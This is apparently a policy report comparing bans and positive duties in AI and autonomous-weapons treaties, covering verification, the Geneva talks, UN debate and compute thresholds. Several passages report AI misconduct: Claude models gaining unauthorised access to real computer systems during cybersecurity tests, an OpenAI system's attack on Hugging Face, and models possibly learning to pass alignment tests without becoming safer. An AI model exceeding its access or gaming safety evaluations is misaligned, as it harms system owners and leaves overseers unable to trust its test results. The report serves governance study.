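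Compliance with a research ban would leave almost no trace. Inspectors could read scientific papers, look at grants and job advertisements, and interview staff, but finding nothing would prove little. A breach might surface through a whistleblower, an intercepted document or a model that was suspiciously good for its declared compute. The MIRI draft would also ban publishing the forbidden research. A publication ban is easy to check, but it would remove one of the inspectors' best sources, because anyone who continued the research would have to keep it secret.

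A ban on recursive self-improvement might be the hardest to verify. Inspectors would have to determine how much of the research AI was doing and how much it sped up progress. METR tried to measure something close to this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had a great deal of non-public data, and the company wanted the assessment. Even so, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. Inspectors in a hostile country would have less access and more reason to suspect staged evidence.

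A narrower ban, covering only large experiments with a particular method, might be easier to verify because inspectors could use many of the same tools as for a training cap. They would still need access to the code to know which method a developer was using.

### A duty to test before release

A model's release is usually public, so inspectors know the date by which the treaty body should have a test report. If the body has none by then, the company's government has probably broken its duty. An inspector can check this in minutes, and like the tanker equipment rule, the reporting rule leaves few occasions to cheat. The check does not show whether the company tested the model properly.

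Verification is difficult partly because nobody has settled what a proper test is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing "verifying" and "auditing" too early. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, for example, but outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned to do well on such tests. An accountant can audit a company's books because there are agreed rules for keeping them, but there are no comparable rules for measuring the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

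Tests just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model may do serious harm while only its developer is using it. Its example is a recent attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs, which a test of the finished model would not reveal.

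Outside reviewers encountered these problems with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe through misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report.

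Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do great harm, rather than on evidence that the company's training or safeguards worked. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

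Anthropic tested its models, wrote up the results and showed them to outside reviewers, which is more than most proposed duties would require. An inspector checking only whether these steps had been taken would have recorded full compliance, but the reviewers, who knew the subject and read the whole document, could not confirm that the tests would have caught a serious problem.

Another limit on testing before release is that inspectors have no evidence from public use. METR said in its March review that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

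#### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to some of these criticisms by letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, and EconoTimes reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and says they should not hold shares in it.

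Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to describe what kind of evidence was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. For the October review, Anthropic could have redacted any part or blocked publication, but it did neither.

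OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and two of them have described theirs in detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say when restrictions affected its conclusions. A complete, unredacted version of the report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

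Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

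Critics say this falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

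The assessors can learn more than they would from reading a company's report, because they can look at training records and question some of the people who did the work. But the companies invited them and, at least at OpenAI, can refuse further requests. A chemical weapons inspector has a legal right to enter a declared factory, and the government can't choose a more lenient inspectorate. Treaty inspectors would need similar rights, although they could probably accept heavy redactions in public reports if the treaty body saw the full text. However, a company's foreign rivals might have seats on that body, and they are among the people it most wants to keep its secrets from.

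### A duty to report incidents

When a developer reports an incident, the report shows compliance. When it reports nothing, there may have been no incident, or the developer may have missed one or kept quiet about it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. Outsiders can detect a breach if a victim, a whistleblower or another company reveals an incident that the developer knew about and did not report.

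Even an honest company can miss incidents in its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

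That search missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff collecting material for METR noticed them and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Under a treaty that required reports within 24 hours of discovery, Anthropic could have reported the January incident more than half a year after it happened and still met the deadline.

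Some failures don't produce a victim who could complain. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. Anyone outside the company was unlikely to notice it, and a treaty would have to define "incident" broadly to cover it.

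A reporting duty would be easier to check if companies also had to keep their logs and let outside inspectors search a sample. Finding an old, unreported incident would show how good the company's own searches were, but it would not prove that the company had hidden the incident. Company staff would still have to keep commercial secrets and users' private conversations from the inspectors, which is easier with records of internal tests than with logs from a public chatbot.

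### Telling forbidden use from permitted use

Inspectors would have to find out what a cluster of chips was doing whether a treaty forbade training military models or required developers to train only civilian ones. Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this matters in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of arms control over technologies with both military and civilian uses.

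Nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses to some degree, so Vaynman and Volpe don't think dual use alone rules out arms control. They focus on how easily outsiders can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more intrusive access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Cooperation is hardest when both are true, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much.

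Advanced AI fits that description well. AI chips have far more legal uses than highly enriched uranium, and a data centre may hold military plans as well as a company's most valuable code. Vaynman and Volpe wrote about distinguishing military from civilian use, whereas many AI rules would distinguish dangerous commercial models from harmless ones. Their reasoning applies at least as strongly to this second distinction, since the same team might produce both models in the same week.

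Negotiators should therefore spend less effort on choosing between a ban and a duty, and more on making forbidden activity look different from permitted activity. The limit on network connections does this, because it leaves a group of chips able to run models but poorly suited to large training runs. Scher and Thiergart also recommend early work on chips that can only run finished models. Requiring every large cluster to be registered would also help, since an unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever its owner was using it for. Protected areas in chips instead limit what an inspection reveals, by letting inspectors check a model without learning how it works.

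Duties can still provide evidence, as they did under New START. As Baker and colleagues note, a treaty can also make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so an inspector who can't determine what a data centre is doing can at least report that its operator refused access.

### The five rules compared

| Rule | What shows compliance | What shows a breach | Who holds the evidence | What stays invisible |
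|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | A matching chip register, and logs that leave too little spare chip time | An unregistered cluster, missing chips or a false log | Data centres, chipmakers and electricity companies | Chips that never entered the register |
| Ban on a dangerous capability | Repeated failure to draw out the ability, which is never conclusive | One convincing demonstration | The developer, until release | Abilities that the tests did not draw out |
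| Ban on a line of research | Almost nothing direct | A witness, a document or a large forbidden experiment | The researchers | Ideas and small experiments |
| Duty to test before release | A dated report that covers the released model | A release without a report | The developer and its evaluators | Whether the tests would have caught a serious problem |
| Duty to report incidents | Reports that agree with the company's logs | An incident that the company knew about but did not report | The developer, and sometimes victims or outside testers | Incidents that nobody noticed |

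## Which kind of commitment will governments accept?

The talks on autonomous weapons offer the most direct evidence, because governments have negotiated bans and duties in the same document. In September 2026 all 128 countries in the talks accepted a text that contained both. In November they failed to agree that the final rules should be legally binding. The countries were more divided over this than over the choice between bans and duties, but the text had lost much of its new content before they all accepted it.

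An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without a human operator stepping in. A drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar transmitter it detects would count, even if a soldier chose the area and the type of target beforehand, but a drone whose pilot picks each target would not.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

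### The two-tier approach

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) proposed a treaty with three parts:

- A general obligation would require governments to maintain "meaningful human control" over the use of force.
- Prohibitions would cover weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without such control. They could also cover any weapon that selects people as targets, even under human control.
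- Positive obligations would apply to all other weapons that select their own targets, so that armies used them only with meaningful human control.

The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, used "meaningful human control" to mean that the operator should understand the weapon and the surroundings, and have time to think. It also meant that the weapon should be predictable and let a person intervene after launch, and that commanders should limit how long it operates, over what area and against which targets.

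Under the campaign's proposal, a navy could keep a warship gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but it would have to train the gun's operators and restrict when they switched it on. A drone that targeted people by their body heat could be illegal no matter how carefully its operators supervised it.

The general obligation was meant to close loopholes. The campaign expected clear prohibitions to make monitoring and enforcement easier, and absolute prohibitions to create a stigma. The claim about monitoring is doubtful for these weapons, since a software update could let a piloted drone choose its own targets without any visible change to the aircraft.

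The two-tier approach, as diplomats call it, bans some autonomous weapons and sets obligations for the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supports a version of it. In a working paper for the talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks but not bridges that an army is using.

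### What the drafters wrote

A group of government experts worked on a text from 2024 to 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has the two-tier structure. It would prohibit governments from:

- using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate
- using them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as those laws require
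- attacking civilians with them
- making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures

The main duty concerns "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts did not define the phrase, but they listed ways to achieve it. A human in a responsible chain of command should assess whether an attack is legal. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and somebody should be able to deactivate it in time. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, so an anti-missile gun in the open ocean could need less supervision than a drone over a city.

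The bans in this draft use the words "prohibited" and "shall", but Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, complained that they largely repeat existing law. Every army is already forbidden to attack civilians, so a ban on attacking them with an autonomous weapon adds little. The duties on human control are newer, but the draft introduces them with the weaker word "should". It uses "must" for some duties, such as investigating possible violations, but mostly where governments already have related legal obligations.

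An earlier, stronger draft from November 2024 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* welcomed that draft because it addressed human control through both a duty and a prohibition. By December 2025 only the duty remained. Human Rights Watch wanted the prohibition restored and a new one added on weapons that target people.

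The experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Some governments thought too much had been given up to reach agreement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the Austrian delegate said that a few delegations had forced major changes and deletions at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted that the need for consensus had left important gaps in the report.

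Drafters can weaken a duty without removing it by making a small change to its wording. In a statement on 1 September, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Within days, Turkish and American diplomats described the standard as "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether a machine could exercise some of the control.

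### The November conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

Support for the proposal was broad. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, the campaign behind the 2019 proposal, published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some may not have had a vote in Geneva, since Stop Killer Robots (2026) also listed over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, and only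 66 of those were parties to the convention. But support had clearly grown from a year earlier, when 42 states made a similar statement (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

The opponents of binding rules included countries that make and export many of the world's weapons. The Express Tribune's 2026 report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted such rules.

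Russia did the most to obstruct the meeting. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

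The chair of the UN talks announced a compromise under which experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument before governments decide whether to make it binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

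The supporters could also use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. South Africa, which also wanted binding negotiations, warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because its value is that the military powers take part.

### Was the obstacle the form or the legal force?

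The sequence of events suggests that legal force was the main obstacle to agreement. In September every party accepted a text with prohibitions and duties, on the understanding that it did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. In November the parties disagreed mainly about the nature of that instrument. The proposed compromises also concerned legal force. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Switzerland had said in September that it was open to something similar.

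Turkey was unusually explicit about its reasons. In a statement recorded by the United Nations on 4 September, the Turkish delegate accepted the text only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. Turkey interpreted "must" throughout the text as referring to duties that states already had. It did not accept "control and human judgment" as a new legal standard, and it opposed using the text as a step towards a binding instrument. The chair, by contrast, had moved human control from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

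A plausible reason to refuse to make the bans binding, even if they mostly repeat existing law, is that a protocol would give other governments and courts an agreed text to interpret, and later conferences could tighten it. A government that expects to rely on autonomous weapons may prefer to keep interpreting the general rules for itself. Russia said in September that human control was important but that each state should choose what form it takes and how to exercise it.

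Whether a commitment was a ban or a duty did make some difference. The ban on weapons without human control disappeared from the text while the matching duty survived, and the ban on targeting people never entered it. India warned against "stigmatization" of new technologies, which applies more to bans than to duties. Russia saw no convincing case for additional "restrictions or prohibitions", a position that rules out new limits in either form.

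Negotiators usually weaken a duty with words such as "should" and "appropriate", and a ban by narrowing the definition of what it prohibits. In a 2022 working paper, for example, China supported prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they are running and that expand their own abilities in ways humans do not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict them very little.

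The main obstacle in Geneva was therefore powerful states' opposition to any new, binding limit on weapons they want. Stanciuc notes that the United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference. A binding duty to keep each attack under close human control could have restricted such a force as much as a ban would have.

### Who joined earlier bans

Governments have accepted binding bans on weapons, including in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The cases below differ mainly in how much the military powers wanted the weapon.

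| Treaty | Main rules | Approximate membership | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, and a duty of care with other lasers | 110 | All five permanent members of the Security Council joined |
| Amended protocol on mines (1996) | Limits on how armies design and use landmines, and duties to record, mark and clear them | Just over 100 | The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined |
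| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Total ban on anti-personnel mines, and duties to destroy stocks and clear land | 160 | The same five stayed out |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Total ban on nuclear weapons, and duties to help victims | Over 70 | No nuclear-armed state has signed |

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent, since governments adopted it by consensus in the same forum, before any army had used such weapons widely. It also has two tiers, under which parties may not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and must take all feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers. Armies could therefore keep the lasers that measure distance and guide bombs, which they valued far more. The protocol has no inspections. The United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, but it dropped its opposition to a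 ban in 1995.

Landmines are the best case for comparing a ban with a set of regulations, because governments negotiated both within two years. The 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons let armies keep anti-personnel mines but required that metal detectors be able to find them. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Many governments and campaigners thought this too weak. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, where no opponent could block it.

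About 50 more countries joined the total ban than joined the protocol regulating mines, but the largest military powers joined only the protocol. Even without those powers, the ban's members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines almost stopped. The ban proved less stable when members felt threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, citing the danger from Russia. Russia had joined the weaker protocol but still laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

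The nuclear ban shows the limits of negotiating a treaty without the countries that have the weapons. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt it, but the nuclear powers and almost all of their allies boycotted the negotiations. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable. That may happen over decades, but so far no government has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

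Mines injure people mostly where armies lay them, so each country that gives them up makes its own land safer. A ban on powerful AI without the United States and China would not give its members the same protection, because if one country built a misaligned superintelligence, people in every country that had signed would still be in danger.

The great powers will sometimes accept a total ban with intrusive inspections, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the time they signed it, they had concluded that they could manage without chemical weapons. No major power has reached that conclusion about autonomous weapons or frontier AI.

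### When inspections reveal too much

Two rivals may both prefer to limit a weapon and still be unable to agree, so military value does not explain every failure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that each side needs enough monitoring to be confident that the other is complying, but monitoring may also reveal where the other side's forces are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring provides that confidence without revealing too much about those forces.

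In simplified form, let *t* be the amount that monitoring reveals. The two sides need a value that satisfies

*t*(reassurance) ≤ *t* ≤ *t*(danger)

where *t*(reassurance) is the least that would convince a suspicious rival, and *t*(danger) is the most that a government can reveal without endangering itself. If *t*(reassurance) is higher than *t*(danger), no level of monitoring works, even if both governments would honestly prefer an agreement.

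Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. They calculated that these arms races accounted for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's leaders feared that inspections would help their enemies, and newspapers later reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. In December 1998 the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq within hours of the inspectors' departure.

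Satellites could verify the 1972 limit on missile launchers by counting silos, without revealing much about how to destroy them. A cap on AI training would be harder to verify, because the United States and China would each want to know where the other's chips were and what they were computing, and some of that work could be military. A complete list of data centres would show a rival which buildings to attack, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits attacks on AI facilities in some circumstances.

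Positive obligations can also reveal information that helps a rival. If a government had to report what its models could do, a rival would learn which abilities to copy or prepare for. A prompt report on a security breach could describe a weakness that engineers had not yet repaired. An army might demonstrate the radio link to an autonomous drone to prove that its operators can call the drone off, but an enemy who saw the demonstration might learn how to jam or imitate the signal.

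For a government concerned about secrecy, a duty is easier to accept only if it reveals less. A duty to maintain an emergency hotline exposes almost nothing. A duty that lets each government decide for itself whether it has kept enough human control also exposes almost nothing, but it gives a rival no reason for confidence. Many duties probably look easy to accept because nobody plans to check them.

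Coe and Vaynman's argument explains only part of the deadlock in Geneva, because the experts' draft contained no inspections to object to. Still, there were signs of the same worry. The draft encouraged governments to exchange information about their legal reviews of weapons, but only voluntarily and with regard to national security. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The lack of inspections may also have made a binding ban less attractive, because a government that obeyed it would have had no good way to check whether its enemies did too.

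### Frontier AI at the United Nations

Talks on frontier AI are at an earlier stage. Governments have no common draft, and the two countries with the most advanced developers disagree with many other countries about what the problem is.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismissed. Less than an hour earlier, Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" of AI and more safeguards. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation.

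France convened a Security Council meeting on AI the next day. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked governments to set safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to establish common standards for testing. The first of these is a prohibition, and the other two are the basis for several duties. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were admitting that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. Britain plans to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

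Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". His objection applies to duties as well as bans if an international body would supervise them. An American promise to test models under American law might be compatible with his position, but an obligation to admit foreign inspectors would not be.

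The United States was more accommodating on autonomous weapons that month. Its diplomats praised the experts' text as a collective success and asked for more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of practice. They had a veto in those talks, and the text let the United States decide how to apply it. This suggests that Washington may accept detailed technical rules for AI if no outside authority can enforce them.

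China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mainly about access to technology. He said that every country should be free to choose its own AI, warned against dividing the world into rival camps, and criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony". He also urged governments to promote open-source models, as China does.

China is less hostile to international institutions than the United States is. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in the weapons talks it said it supported further development of rules by consensus. But its preference for open models limits what it could easily accept. A Chinese developer could meet a duty to test a model before publishing the weights, but not a duty to shut down or monitor every copy afterwards. A ban on releasing capable models would hurt Chinese companies especially. China might also see a low cap on training compute as an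 attempt to preserve the American lead, much as the Soviet Union suspected American motives in the nuclear talks of 1946.

On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could contain bans, duties or both, but independent oversight is close to what Kratsios had rejected two months earlier. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

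### Do duties attract more signatures?

Treaty membership gives only weak support for the idea that governments accept duties more readily than bans, even though duties usually require less. The total ban on mines has more members than the milder protocol on mines, and the treaty banning chemical weapons has 193 members even though it subjects them to inspections.

Undemanding agreements on AI have not attracted many signatures either. The Call for Control started with 20 countries and the Paris Call with no more than nine. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, made up of voluntary duties. Fewer than 60 countries endorsed it, and Russia and China did not. More countries have supported or been open to negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

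These comparisons are rough because governments also decide whether to sign based on who is asking, how hard the organisers lobby and whether their allies are taking part. The host of a summit may invite only a few countries. A statement of support for negotiations also commits a government to less than ratifying a treaty does.

Within a single negotiation, weaker wording does seem to help. The experts in Geneva got everyone's consent by removing a ban, writing "should" instead of "must" and leaving the legal status open. A 2025 General Assembly resolution won 156 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots, partly because it only asked governments to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation". A year later, the campaign counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument. In both cases the weaker wording changed what governments would have to do and whether it was binding, and a switch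 from a ban to a duty was at most part of that change.

Whether a rule is a ban or a duty affects which governments bear the burden. A ban places little burden on a government that never wanted what it forbids, which is why dozens of countries without nuclear weapons could easily join the nuclear ban. A duty can burden every government that accepts it. Countries without a chemical industry still have to pass laws under the chemical weapons treaty, and poor countries have struggled to build the laboratories that the International Health Regulations require. Governments often sign such duties and then fail to carry them out, so the number of signatures overstates what they have accepted.

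A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP could attract many members fairly quickly. Most countries have no company that could break it, and their governments might welcome a limit on American and Chinese power. The ban would mainly constrain the United States and China, and neither has shown any interest in such a limit. A duty to test frontier models would also fall mainly on those two countries, but it would let their companies keep building. Washington and Beijing are therefore more likely to accept it, provided that their own agencies run the tests. Each government would then have to trust the other's results.

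## Which kind of rule can keep up with AI progress?

A limit written as a number is easy to check but may become largely ineffective within three or four years. A ban on a purpose or a capability stays effective longer, but inspectors need tests to apply it, and those tests go out of date. A duty to follow the current standard works only while somebody keeps the standard up to date. All three kinds of rule therefore need a procedure for changing them, and past treaties have varied greatly in how quickly they could change.

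### How a compute threshold ages

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *r* every year, a capability that needs *C*₀ operations today will need

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

operations after *t* years. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a rate of about sixfold, which would shorten this to 2.6 years. Those are the upper and lower limits in the MIRI draft treaty, so a developer could by then train a model that the treaty had once banned without even reporting it.

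| Years after signing | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

The draft's limit on chips would also become less effective over time. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and at first these would need about two years to reach the upper limit on training compute. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 80 days. If it grew sixfold each year, they would need about 20 days.

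Scher and colleagues point out that, to keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters they monitor by two-thirds each year. If they started at 16 chips, they would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

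In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models misses many of them. Better algorithms are only part of the explanation, since Kaplan also says that outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's compute.

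Two users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much this matters. The pseudonymous post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶, and that the important number is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

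Nesov's point is fair, but the margin is still thin. The MIRI draft's upper limit is a hundredth of 10²⁶. If algorithms kept improving at the usual rates, a developer could stay within that limit and match a 10²⁶ model from 2026 by early 2031, or by mid-2029 at the faster rate.

Both rates are averages and may not apply to a small hidden cluster. Much of the historical gain probably came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help large training runs much more than small ones. But among smaller models, some developers get the same performance with about a sixtieth of the compute that others need, so one company with a good secret method could be years ahead of the average.

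A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed it, including companies whose models are unremarkable by then. The technology investor David Sacks made this complaint about an American bill that would treat any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier AI. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thinks the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A threshold can even be too strict and too lax at the same time, covering a harmless model that was trained inefficiently while missing a dangerous one that needed less compute.

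### Limits on what a model can do

A rule that names the danger directly avoids this drift. The chemical weapons treaty defines a weapon by its purpose, so it bans new poisons automatically, even when its schedules don't yet list them. Likewise, a ban on models that help novices make pathogens would mean the same thing in 2036 as in 2026, however little compute such a model needed by then.

The difficulty moves to the tests. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, stop being informative within months or years because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

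*score* = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how closely the benchmark's questions match one another in difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. If α is 2, models one, two, and three units above the benchmark's difficulty score 88%, 98%, and 99.8%. A regulator can easily tell the first two models apart but would struggle to separate the last two.

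In December 2025 Ho and colleagues ranked the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the most difficult benchmarks they had. They judged that such benchmarks were still well beyond the best models. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. A treaty that used this test as its upper limit would have needed a new test in less than a year.

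A treaty body could instead set its limit on a scale that combines many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, researchers can use the scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and can add harder benchmarks as old ones lose their value. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

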